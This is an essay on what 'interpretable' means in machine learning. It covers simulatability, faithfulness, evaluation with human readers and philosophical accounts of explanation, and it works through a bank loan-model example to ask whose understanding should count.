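# Interpretable to Whom? Human Cognitive Limits in the Definition of Interpretability

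## What does "interpretable" mean, and where does a person enter the definition?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a reader can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as "lend" or "refuse". The reader is the person or system that an explanation is for, such as an engineer looking for a fault, a doctor weighing a diagnosis, or an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan. Definitions of interpretability often specify little about this reader beyond "a human".

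Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, are a standard example of an interpretable model. Suppose a bank uses a tree whose first question is whether the applicant earns more than $40,000 a year. If so, the output is "lend". If not, the second question is whether the applicant owns a home, and the output is "lend" for owners and "refuse" for non-owners. The tree has five nodes, made up of two questions and three end points, called leaves. A loan officer can learn it in a minute, work out the decision for any applicant, and notice that debts don't affect the decision.

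Now suppose the bank adds more records and attributes and lets the same tree grow to about 5,000 nodes. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) points out that each leaf yields one if-then rule. About half the nodes of such a tree are leaves, so the bank now has some 2,500 rules. At twenty seconds a rule, the officer would need about fourteen hours to read them all, and would still have to compare them with one another to learn how the tree treats applicants in general. A person can inspect every part of either tree, but can follow only the small one as a whole.

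### Models, explanations and faithfulness

An explanation is what the reader sees: a rule, a list of weighted features, a diagram or a text. For the five-node tree, a drawing of the model is already an explanation. A large neural network can't be read this way, so researchers usually produce an explanation afterwards, using a separate method. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the first case transparency and the second post-hoc interpretability.

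Transparent models and post-hoc explanations differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. A transparent model is its own explanation, so its faithfulness is rarely in question, while that of a post-hoc explanation always is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would equal that model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the reader may not know which cases those are.

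An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misstate how the model reached them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second, simpler model meant to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions from race. A defendant who read that explanation would conclude that the court's software had used race, when it had not.

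Rudin's argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about one part of a model can be true but incomplete. Rudin separately objects that such partial explanations may omit too much to be useful. For example, a map of the parts of an image that a classifier relies on can be nearly identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

Faithfulness concerns the explanation and the model, so it can be defined without mentioning a reader. Other qualities of an explanation depend on the people using it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility,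 which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals. Sun also describes explanations as inherently simplified approximations of a model's workings. How much simplification is needed depends on who the explanation is for.

### "A human" and "reasonable" time

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". They started from a dictionary definition of "interpret" and added "to a human", but they do not specify which human.

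Doshi-Velez and Kim were aware of the gap. Later in the same paper, they list the user's expertise and available time among factors that might change the kind of explanation a task needs. A decision at a patient's bedside allows little time, while a scientist studying a large data set may have hours or days. Domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. Doshi-Velez and Kim present these points as hypotheses to test by experiment, and they don't revise their definition.

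Lipton's proposal is more concrete. He suggests that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which he calls simulatability. To fully understand a model, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, "in reasonable time", step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A person can easily do this for the five-node tree, but not for a neural network that needs a billion multiplications for one output. At one multiplication a second, without stopping, that would take about 32 years.

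Between those extremes, the answer depends on what "reasonable" means, which Lipton concedes is subjective. He doubts that this matters much, because human cognition is limited and so the ambiguity "might only span several orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand, separate a ten-second calculation from one that takes nearly three hours. A range that wide still excludes the billion multiplications, but it can't settle whether a bank's model is interpretable to a loan officer with ten minutes per file. Most disputes about moderately sized models fall inside this range.

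The online essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects to simulatability itself. It argues that a person can only simulate a model that performs at human level or below, so the definition would exclude the systems that alignment researchers most want to understand. This seems too strong for narrow tasks, because a person can work through a short formula that forecasts better than their own judgement. The objection has more force for large models that do many things well.

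### Why Lipton denies that trees and linear models are intrinsically interpretable

Lipton concludes from the limits of human cognition that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. Each class contains models that no person could simulate. A linear model multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, which is easy to follow with five features but hopeless with 50,000. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which is well defined but which no human can meaningfully process. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than models this large.

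The size of a tree can grow much faster than the work of using it. The bank's large tree has about 2,500 questions, but if it is well balanced, a single application passes through only about a dozen of them. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. An officer checking one refusal needs only the dozen or so questions that led to it, while an auditor who wants to know whether the bank disadvantages some group of applicants needs the whole tree.

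Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested the second subtype by having 1,000 people run models by hand. In one of their trees, one input reaches its leaf at depth 5, after 17 elementary operations, and another at depth 10, after 32. The researchers expected the longer path to be harder, and across the study participants did take longer and make more mistakes as the number of operations rose. Trees and logistic regression (a kind of linear model) proved easier than neural networks, in line with common opinion. The networks had only one hidden layer of three units, and participants followed worksheets that broke the sums into steps. The data were synthetic so that participants' knowledge of a real subject wouldn't affect the results. The study therefore supports the usual ranking for small models of similar accuracy,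 but it gives no reason to think that a model's class matters more than its size.

Lipton defines two weaker notions of transparency for models too big to simulate. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) place decision trees on this scale by size: a small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complex features is only algorithmically transparent.

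Even decomposability can mislead. Each weight in a linear model looks meaningful alone, but its meaning depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Even a short path can contain conditions that don't affect the result. Izza and colleagues (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that paths often contain such conditions. In the bank's five-node tree, an applicant who earns $30,000 and owns a home follows the path "does not earn more than $40,000, and owns a home", but the tree lends to every homeowner, so the first condition is irrelevant. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions, a tree's paths can contain arbitrarily many irrelevant conditions. They conclude that decision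 trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means succinct explanations.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) still describes decision trees as "inherently interpretable", and then lists depth, number of nodes and number of leaves as measures of their complexity. Lipton's argument is compatible with calling a particular small tree easy to read, but it implies that we can't conclude people can understand a model just because it is a tree.

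### Three ways to evaluate interpretability

If a model's class does not determine whether it is interpretable, somebody has to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible checks into three kinds, each involving a different assumption about the reader.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. To test a diagnostic aid, researchers give it to doctors and see whether they diagnose better, ideally comparing them with doctors who receive human-written explanations. This assumes only that the doctors in the study resemble the doctors who will use the system. The method is slow and expensive, and a good result with doctors is weak evidence that the explanations would help patients.

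In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting what a model will do. This lets researchers recruit more people for less money, but they have to assume that what is clear to a layperson in the simplified task will also be clear to the intended user at work.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers test a method without human participants by showing that it scores well on a proxy measure, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model. Doshi-Velez and Kim attach the condition that experiments with people have already shown that the proxy tracks understanding. Without such experiments, people enter the evaluation only through an untested guess that shallower trees or models with fewer features are easier to understand.

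That condition often seems to go unmet. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a bibliographic database. Only 253 had search terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and only 128 of the 18,254 (0.7%) reported one. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed any paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users. They argue that even if they undercounted tenfold, the share would be 7%. Many of the 128 papers did not disclose the participants' expertise or education, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

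### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Two of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose have become common tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, the reader receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For example, a reader given the bank's small tree and an applicant who earns $30,000 and owns a home should answer "lend".

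In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. For example, if an applicant who earns $30,000 and owns no home is refused, a reader who understands the tree will answer that either a salary above $40,000 or owning a home would have reversed the decision.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran modified versions of both tests on people. In the forward test, readers studied explained examples and then predicted the model's output for different inputs, because an explanation shown beside the input it explains can give the output away. In the counterfactual test, readers received an input that had already been edited and predicted the model's output for it, because open-ended answers are hard to collect in quantity. In one item, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative had rated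 "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited review began "Mostly just bothers" and kept the funny moment. The model still labeled it positive. Five of six readers predicted this with an explanation, compared with three of six without one.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods and found a clear improvement in only two settings. One method helped with tables of personal data, and another helped in the counterfactual test. Readers' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly. The readers were 32 trained undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations relied on probabilities and other quantitative ideas. Some reported trouble remembering what they had learned from 16 examples when they had to make predictions. The study therefore measured how well the explanations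 helped numerate students who were working partly from memory.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, turn the forward test into a score:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured the same difference for edited questions. They asked 28 volunteers to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer a yes/no question after a change in its wording or conditions. With the model's own explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a utility of 0.02, and confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. We can't conclude much from a two-point gain in accuracy with so few volunteers. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it is a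 good reason to test readers instead of asking them whether they understood.

### Which reader, and what can that reader take in?

The P in the formula is a probability for a particular group of people, and it may differ for another group. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation clear to specialists in neural networks may be opaque to experts in the field where the model is used, and vice versa. Authors still disagree about whether the definition of interpretability should depend on the audience. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability relative to an observer, while *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats it as a feature of the model's form, independent of domain knowledge.

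"Understandable to a human" thus leaves open which reader is meant and how much that reader can take in. The bank's loan officer, its auditor and the applicant it refused want different things from the same tree. How much each can take in depends on the time available, what he or she already knows and the limits of working memory (the small store in which people hold information for a few seconds). Answering one question does not answer the other. Even if the bank knew exactly how many rules an officer can follow, it would still have to decide whether to write the explanation for the officer or the applicant.

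## Is interpretability a property of a model or a relation to a reader?

Interpretability is arguably a relation between a model and a reader. To interpret a model is to understand it, and understanding is a state of some person or system. Whether a reader reaches that state depends on the concepts they already have, what they want to find out and what they are able to do. "This model is interpretable" is therefore incomplete unless the context makes clear who the reader is, just as "this shelf is within reach" is incomplete unless we know who is reaching.

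Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers' methods for explaining models lack a well-defined goal until they say what it means for an agent to understand a model.

An opponent can reject the first step and use "interpretable" to describe a model's form, such as being short or additive. But people care about these forms because they expect them to help somebody. Whether a short formula does help is then a separate question, and the answer depends on who is reading it.

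### Opacity relative to an agent at a time

Philosophers of science already had a relational definition of opacity, the opposite of interpretability. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, most of which run too many calculations too fast for any person or group to reproduce or understand the process in practice.

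Whether a model is opaque depends on both the agent and the time. The bank's small decision tree may be opaque to a new loan officer on Monday and clear by Friday, though the tree hasn't changed. The agent also affects which elements are relevant. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to include.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies the definition to machine learning. He points out that developers are often the first to ask for an explanation, even though they usually have access to every number their model has learned. For Zednik, an element is relevant if the agent knows it and can cite it to explain something else about the system. An engineer repairing a loan model needs to identify the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs, while a bank teller needs to know only what to type in and which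 output to pass on. *Grounds for trust* (2019) restates Humphreys's condition as whether the agent can access and survey the steps of a justification. This fits the developers' position well, because they can look up any of a billion weights but can't survey them all.

Zednik also takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. A good explanation method lets an agent use these resources more efficiently, so it can make a system less opaque to the agent even if the agent's abilities haven't changed.

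Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tracing all opacity to the agent's limitations. Another possible source is what Humphreys later called representational opacity. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the features that a neural network constructs may stand for quantities with no clear meaning to scientists in the field. More time or a faster computer might not make these quantities easier to understand.

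Representational opacity shows that readers can be limited by their concepts as well as by the time they have to go through the steps. This is consistent with the relational view. Whether a model is interpretable depends on both the model and the reader, just as whether a shelf is within reach depends on both its height and the person's.

### Judging an answer by its audience

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about explanation. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (not the Kim who wrote with Doshi-Velez), distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, which define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, from pragmatic theories, which define it as a good answer for a particular explainer to give to a particular audience.

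Suppose a kindergartner asks a medical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome, and the researcher hands him a scientific paper about chromosome 21. On a non-pragmatic theory, the boy has been given an explanation but has not understood it. A pragmatist would say that the researcher has not explained it well. Now suppose a teacher shows the boy a picture of humans descending from apes. Kim notes that the picture is inaccurate, because humans and apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. On a non-pragmatic theory, this inaccuracy rules the picture out as an explanation, while on a pragmatic theory the picture can still be a useful start.

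The two examples raise separate issues, one about the audience and the other about truth. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) distinguishes pragmatists from realists by their willingness to allow radically false statements in an explanation. Páez wants to relax the truth requirement because he thinks many machine learning models make it impossible to meet. But a theory can account for the audience and still require accuracy. *Scientific Explanation* (2022) requires an explanation both to depict what is responsible for the thing explained and to be able to create human understanding.

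Many philosophers have regarded the audience as a side issue. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) quotes Strevens, who compares a philosopher who studies how scientists communicate to an astronomer who studies the atmosphere to see the stars more clearly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a pragmatist who wants to challenge this view would have to show that whether an answer explains something depends on the audience's interests even once the question is fully specified. It is not enough that one audience wants to know about the photoelectric effect and another about starlight.

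The usual example is a fatal road accident. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake block and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that what makes an answer relevant depends on the context. His critics replied that this would let anything explain anything, given a suitable choice of relevance. Harding and colleagues answer that all four experts cite parts of one causal story, and that the audience affects only which part is worth mentioning. This seems right for causal questions about models, too. A refused applicant and an auditor ask the bank different questions, but the same decision tree determines both answers.

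### The grasp-ability test

Kim favours pragmatic theories for AI, since he sees no point in an explanation that users can't understand. But he warns that if the only aim were to make oncologists trust a program's diagnoses, a hypnotic explanation would count as a good one.

Under his remedy, the grasp-ability test, an explanation of the form "x because y" is good to the extent that its audience can then answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation must also be reasonably accurate about the system's internal workings, and the audience must not answer correctly by luck. The questions test whether the audience understands the explanation or can only repeat it. A boy whose mother tells him that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet can repeat this, but he may have no idea what would have happened without them.

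In Kim's main example, an online system refuses a mortgage to a Black applicant, who accuses the bank of racial discrimination. The bank submits ten fake applications as strong as the real one, five from white applicants and five from Black applicants. The system accepts all five white applicants and two of the Black ones. The bank discovers that the system had linked African American names to poor zip codes, and poverty to repayment, and offers this as its explanation. Kim would test whether the applicant understands it by asking whether a whiter-sounding name would have made approval more likely, which is the correct answer, or less likely.

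This question is too easy. A guess between two options is right half the time. Kim's condition about luck addresses this by requiring several questions, since someone guessing on five independent two-option questions would get them all right only about 3% of the time. But an applicant who already suspected discrimination would choose "more likely" before hearing any explanation. To measure what the explanation added, the examiner needs to compare people who received it with people who didn't, as in the utility score of Barez and colleagues. It would also help to ask about zip codes, which the applicant is less likely to have guessed.

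The accuracy requirement compares the explanation with the system and, unlike the rest of the test, does not depend on the audience. Kim thus rules out the hypnotist by adding a non-pragmatic condition to a pragmatic theory.

### The communication-first account

Harding and colleagues judge an explanation by the decisions it leads to. They model a conversation between a speaker and a listener who has asked why something happened. The listener assigns a probability to each of several possible causal structures. He must also choose an action, and how well each action turns out depends on which structure is true. The speaker knows the true structure and wants to help, so she tends to choose the message that will lead him to the best result, after subtracting a penalty for the effort of producing and processing it. The penalty is larger for long or obscure messages, which is how the model allows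 for limited attention.

The value of an explanation is then a difference:

goodness = listener's expected payoff with the explanation − listener's expected payoff without it

In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He gives equal probability to four possibilities: thatch alone matters, drought alone matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. Replacing it has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if drought alone matters and −1 otherwise. In fact, a fire needs both.

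Alice can answer "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Both answers are true, and they are equally informative because each rules out exactly one of Bob's four possibilities, but one is more useful than the other. In the model, the better an action looks to Bob, the more likely he is to choose it, and a parameter sets how reliably he does so. If this parameter is 1 and Bob takes Alice's words literally, the numbers are as follows.

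| Alice's answer | Bob's expected payoff from keeping the thatch | Chance that Bob replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | 62% |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | −1.00 | 73% |
| "Because there was a drought" | −0.33 | 58% |

The answer about the drought is true, but it leaves Bob slightly worse off than silence would, because it makes him more likely to keep a dangerous roof. The size of the effect depends on how Bob decides. If he always took the option that looked better, he would replace the roof in all three cases, and neither answer would make any difference to him.

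Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. Alice tells him, "because you were late". Bob already knew that, but he can infer that the birthday isn't a reason, since Alice would have mentioned it, and he can apologise accordingly. People can make the same inference from explanations of models. If a refusal letter mentions only income, many applicants will conclude that nothing else counted.

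Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. For these cases, Harding and colleagues propose a general-purpose decision, in which the listener tries to pick a variable he could change to alter the outcome. This decision is close to the counterfactual simulation used to test explanations of models.

The account assumes a well-informed speaker who wants to help, which limits how well it applies to AI. A bank that would prefer fewer appeals is not such a speaker. The goodness score measures how useful an explanation is and includes no separate check against the facts. Harding and colleagues say they could drop both assumptions about the speaker in later work, but a theory of honest conversation can't by itself protect a reader from a misleading explanation.

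### The case for a standard set by the mechanism

Because of that worry, some researchers want a standard that doesn't depend on the reader's reaction. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, discuss a common definition of interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. They accept it for policy and compliance but find it too weak for safety, because an explanation can satisfy an observer without reflecting what happens inside the model. Producing plausible explanations for the wrong reasons doesn't make a model safer. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained much more confidence than accuracy, which shows that the risk is real.

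Philosophical accounts of science face the same difficulty. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of the philosopher Henk de Regt's book, objects that his conditions for understanding might admit just-so stories, which fit the evidence and are easy to follow but were made up to suit the case.

Seet and colleagues therefore favour mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network through its internal components and their causal roles. Researchers can test such an explanation by intervening on the network, without asking whether anyone finds the explanation satisfying. Suppose that, according to an explanation of a bank's neural network, one component records whether the applicant owns a home. Researchers run the network on a homeowner and on a similar applicant who doesn't own a home, then copy that component's value from the first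 run into the second. If the explanation is right, the second applicant's result should change as though they owned a home.

The argument refutes definitions based on satisfaction. It is weaker against definitions that require readers to predict the model's outputs, because a false explanation will often lead to false predictions. Some false explanations would still pass a prediction test. The race-based explanation in Rudin's example could predict most outputs of a model that never used race, and only a test of the model's mechanism would reliably expose the error.

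But a mechanistic standard still depends on the reader. Under the definition that Seet and colleagues adopt, researchers must turn a network's workings into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts". A complete list of the network's weights and operations would describe the mechanism perfectly but would not meet that definition. Seet and colleagues also attribute much of the difficulty of interpreting brains to a mismatch between the functions that neurons compute and those that people use in mathematics, which makes the difficulty partly a matter of how the system relates to its reader.

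The mechanism may not even determine how to divide a network into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into simpler components called features. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where scientists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. They argue that the level that matters most in practice depends largely on whether researchers want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

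### Real mechanisms and interpreter-relative explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine the two positions. They argue that a network that performs well on new data has learned real internal structure, and that its computations contain an implicit explanation of its outputs. Researchers may or may not succeed in extracting that explanation.

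They measure success by what they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match those the network computes there on a chosen set of inputs. The definition mentions an explanation, a model and a set of inputs, but no reader.

This is stricter than matching outputs. A tree that checked home ownership first, and then checked income only for non-owners, would make the same decisions as the bank's five-node tree, which starts with income. But it would be a wrong account of the bank's tree, because it implies that the bank checks whether high earners own a home, which it never does.

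Faithfulness does not depend on the reader, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation is "interpreter-relative" in two ways. It is theory-laden, meaning that it depends on the interpreter's concepts, prior beliefs and sense of what is easy to understand. It is also value-laden, meaning that it depends on what the interpreter wants to do. For example, a coarse explanation can be enough to steer a model roughly but not to guarantee its behaviour.

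Automated methods also depend partly on the reader. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the data, but researchers who use one have already assumed that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. They make such assumptions partly because they believe them and partly because they expect people to find the results easier to understand.

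Faithfulness also depends partly on the reader, because its definition includes the word "closely". Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that a neural network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. An explanation could therefore be faithful enough for a researcher who is exploring but not for a safety inspector.

A reader's purposes can set the data, the measure and the tolerance for judging an explanation, but whether the explanation meets that standard depends on the model. The reader therefore can't decide that an explanation is faithful, just as a carpenter can choose how closely a door must fit but not whether it does. The doubts of Williams and colleagues do count against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that each model has a single implicit explanation. If several decompositions are equally good,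 an explanation may be faithful at one level without describing another. Many other explanations will still fail at every level.

### Is it a matter of taste?

The obvious objection to the relational view is that it makes interpretability subjective. If a model is interpretable only relative to a particular reader, a developer could call any model interpretable by finding someone who claims to understand it, and nobody could disprove the claim.

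Only some qualities of an explanation vary with the reader. The bank can tell a refused applicant, "A salary above $40,000 or owning a home would have changed the decision." It can give an engineer the same information as a path through the tree, with thresholds and node numbers. The two versions differ in vocabulary and detail, and each would be harder for the other reader to understand. But if the bank told either of them that debts caused the refusal, the explanation would be false, however clear or welcome they found it. *GFGE* states that interpretability, in its observer-relative sense, doesn't guarantee fidelity, which must be evaluated separately.

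Ease varies with the reader, but it is still a matter of fact. Suppose researchers give the bank's tree to loan officers with a year's experience and ask them to predict its output for 50 applications, with thirty seconds for each. The officers get 95% right, and first-time applicants under the same conditions get 70%. These made-up results are consistent, just as a shelf can be within reach for a tall person but not for a short one. Other researchers could repeat the test with similar people and expect similar scores. An officer who insisted that the tree was clear but scored no better than chance would be wrong about how well they understood it.

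De Regt's work provides an example from physics. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, which depends on their skills. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) adds that the theories that meet this criterion can change over time. Still, an examiner could test whether a particular group of physicists can recognise a theory's consequences in this way.

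Interpretability to a reader also comes in degrees. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes interpretability as a spectrum, and Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that how well someone understands a system depends on their mental capacity and background knowledge, among other things. On this view, a system too complex for any human to understand lies at one end of the spectrum. People may call it opaque without naming a reader, but only because it is opaque to every human reader.

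The objection is still partly right. The bank can measure how well officers or applicants understand the tree, but the measurement doesn't establish which score is high enough. Kim suggests that regulators set a minimum for each domain, and he compares this to the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, a convention that scientists agreed on. Measurement also doesn't determine whose understanding should be tested. A developer who tests a model on its own engineers and then advertises it as "interpretable" may be reporting a true result, but about people other than those who need to understand the model.

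## Whose understanding should count?

Different kinds of people read a loan model, so a bank that wants its model to be interpretable has to decide who should understand it. Suppose the bank replaces its small decision tree with a model that adds up points for thirty attributes, including income, debts, home ownership and zip code. Applicants need 600 points. The bank refuses a woman who earns $30,000 and rents her home because she scores 580.

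At least four people may want an explanation: the applicant, the loan officer who handles her file, the developer who built the model and an outside auditor. The times in the table are only plausible guesses.

| Reader | Question | Knowledge | Time | Harm if the explanation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and can I change or contest the decision? | Her own finances and history, but little about lending or statistics | Ten minutes with a letter | She accepts a wrongful refusal, or spends a year fixing the wrong thing |
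| Loan officer | Can I rely on this score for this person? | Lending rules and local customers, but little about the model | Ten minutes per file | Good customers lose loans, and others get loans they can't repay |
| Developer | Which part of the model causes its errors? | Statistics, code and the training data, but less about applicants' lives | Days or weeks | A fault stays in the model and affects every later applicant |
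| Auditor | Does the model treat groups of applicants lawfully? | Law and audit methods, with varying technical skill | Weeks, for thousands of decisions | Discrimination continues with an auditor's approval |

The one-line explanation "Paying off $4,000 of card debt would have raised your score to 600" answers part of the applicant's question. It is little help to a developer who wants to know why the model misjudges self-employed people, and an auditor can't tell from it how the model treats a whole neighbourhood.

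### Roles, aims and knowledge

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Creators own or build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system.

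One person can hold several roles. In Tomsett and colleagues' loan example, the senior employees who set the decision logic are executors, and the customer-facing staff who pass on the decisions are operators. An officer who can overrule the score would be both an operator and an executor. Tomsett and colleagues also list a reader missing from the table, the past borrower, who may not know that their records trained the model.

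Tomsett and colleagues then ask what each role needs. They distinguish explanations of particular outputs from transparency, meaning information about the system's inner workings and training data. Data-subjects need only transparency, since they never see the outputs. Executors mainly need explanations, while creators and examiners need both. An auditor investigating last year's refusals also needs the explanations as they stood at the time. The bank must have stored them or be able to regenerate them exactly, which could be expensive if it keeps updating the model.

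The roles can conflict. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. The refused applicant could move $4,000 of debt to a relative for a month and apply again without becoming any more likely to repay the loan.

In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argue that intelligibility, their umbrella term for interpretability and related properties, is valuable only because it helps people achieve their goals. They conclude that people with different goals need different kinds of intelligibility.

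People affected by a system can usually change only its inputs, so they need what Zhou and Danks call difference-making intelligibility, which means knowing how the output would have changed if the inputs had been different. This requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Someone can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies x + y by x − y. Even a deep neural network can be intelligible in this sense, because researchers can probe it with test inputs.

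Users such as the loan officer need function-based intelligibility, which means knowing what the system is for and when it works. For instance, the loan officer has to know that the score estimates the chance of default within two years and that nobody has tested it on self-employed applicants. Only engineers, who want to change the system, need causal-process intelligibility, or knowledge of its internal workings. The bank can therefore explain a refusal without revealing trade secrets, because the applicant doesn't need the details that competitors would want.

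This account gives the applicant too little, because she can contest the decision as well as change her inputs. To contest it, she needs to know whether the bank recorded her debts correctly and whether it may lawfully use her zip code. A list of changes that would have led to approval may not tell her either. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision arose, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. An applicant who wants to appeal needs some explanation and some justification.

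Zhou and Danks also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it helps people reach their goals. They are mainly thinking of simplifications. The bank might tell its officers that points rise steadily with income, when they stop rising at $500,000. In a branch where no customer earns that much, the error is harmless and the rule is easier to remember. But an auditor who relied on it could misjudge how the bank treats its richest customers. Zhou and Danks also note that a person's goals change over time. A simplification is therefore safe only while its reader uses it for its intended purpose.

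In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need. Role-based frameworks tend to assume that a model's creators are experts in machine learning and therefore want detailed debugging tools, but an auditor may want the same detail without having the same expertise. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they probably need different explanations because the doctor knows more medicine.

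Suresh and colleagues describe a reader's knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the reader's wider surroundings. Needs include seven objectives, such as debugging a model, checking that it complies with the law and contesting a decision.

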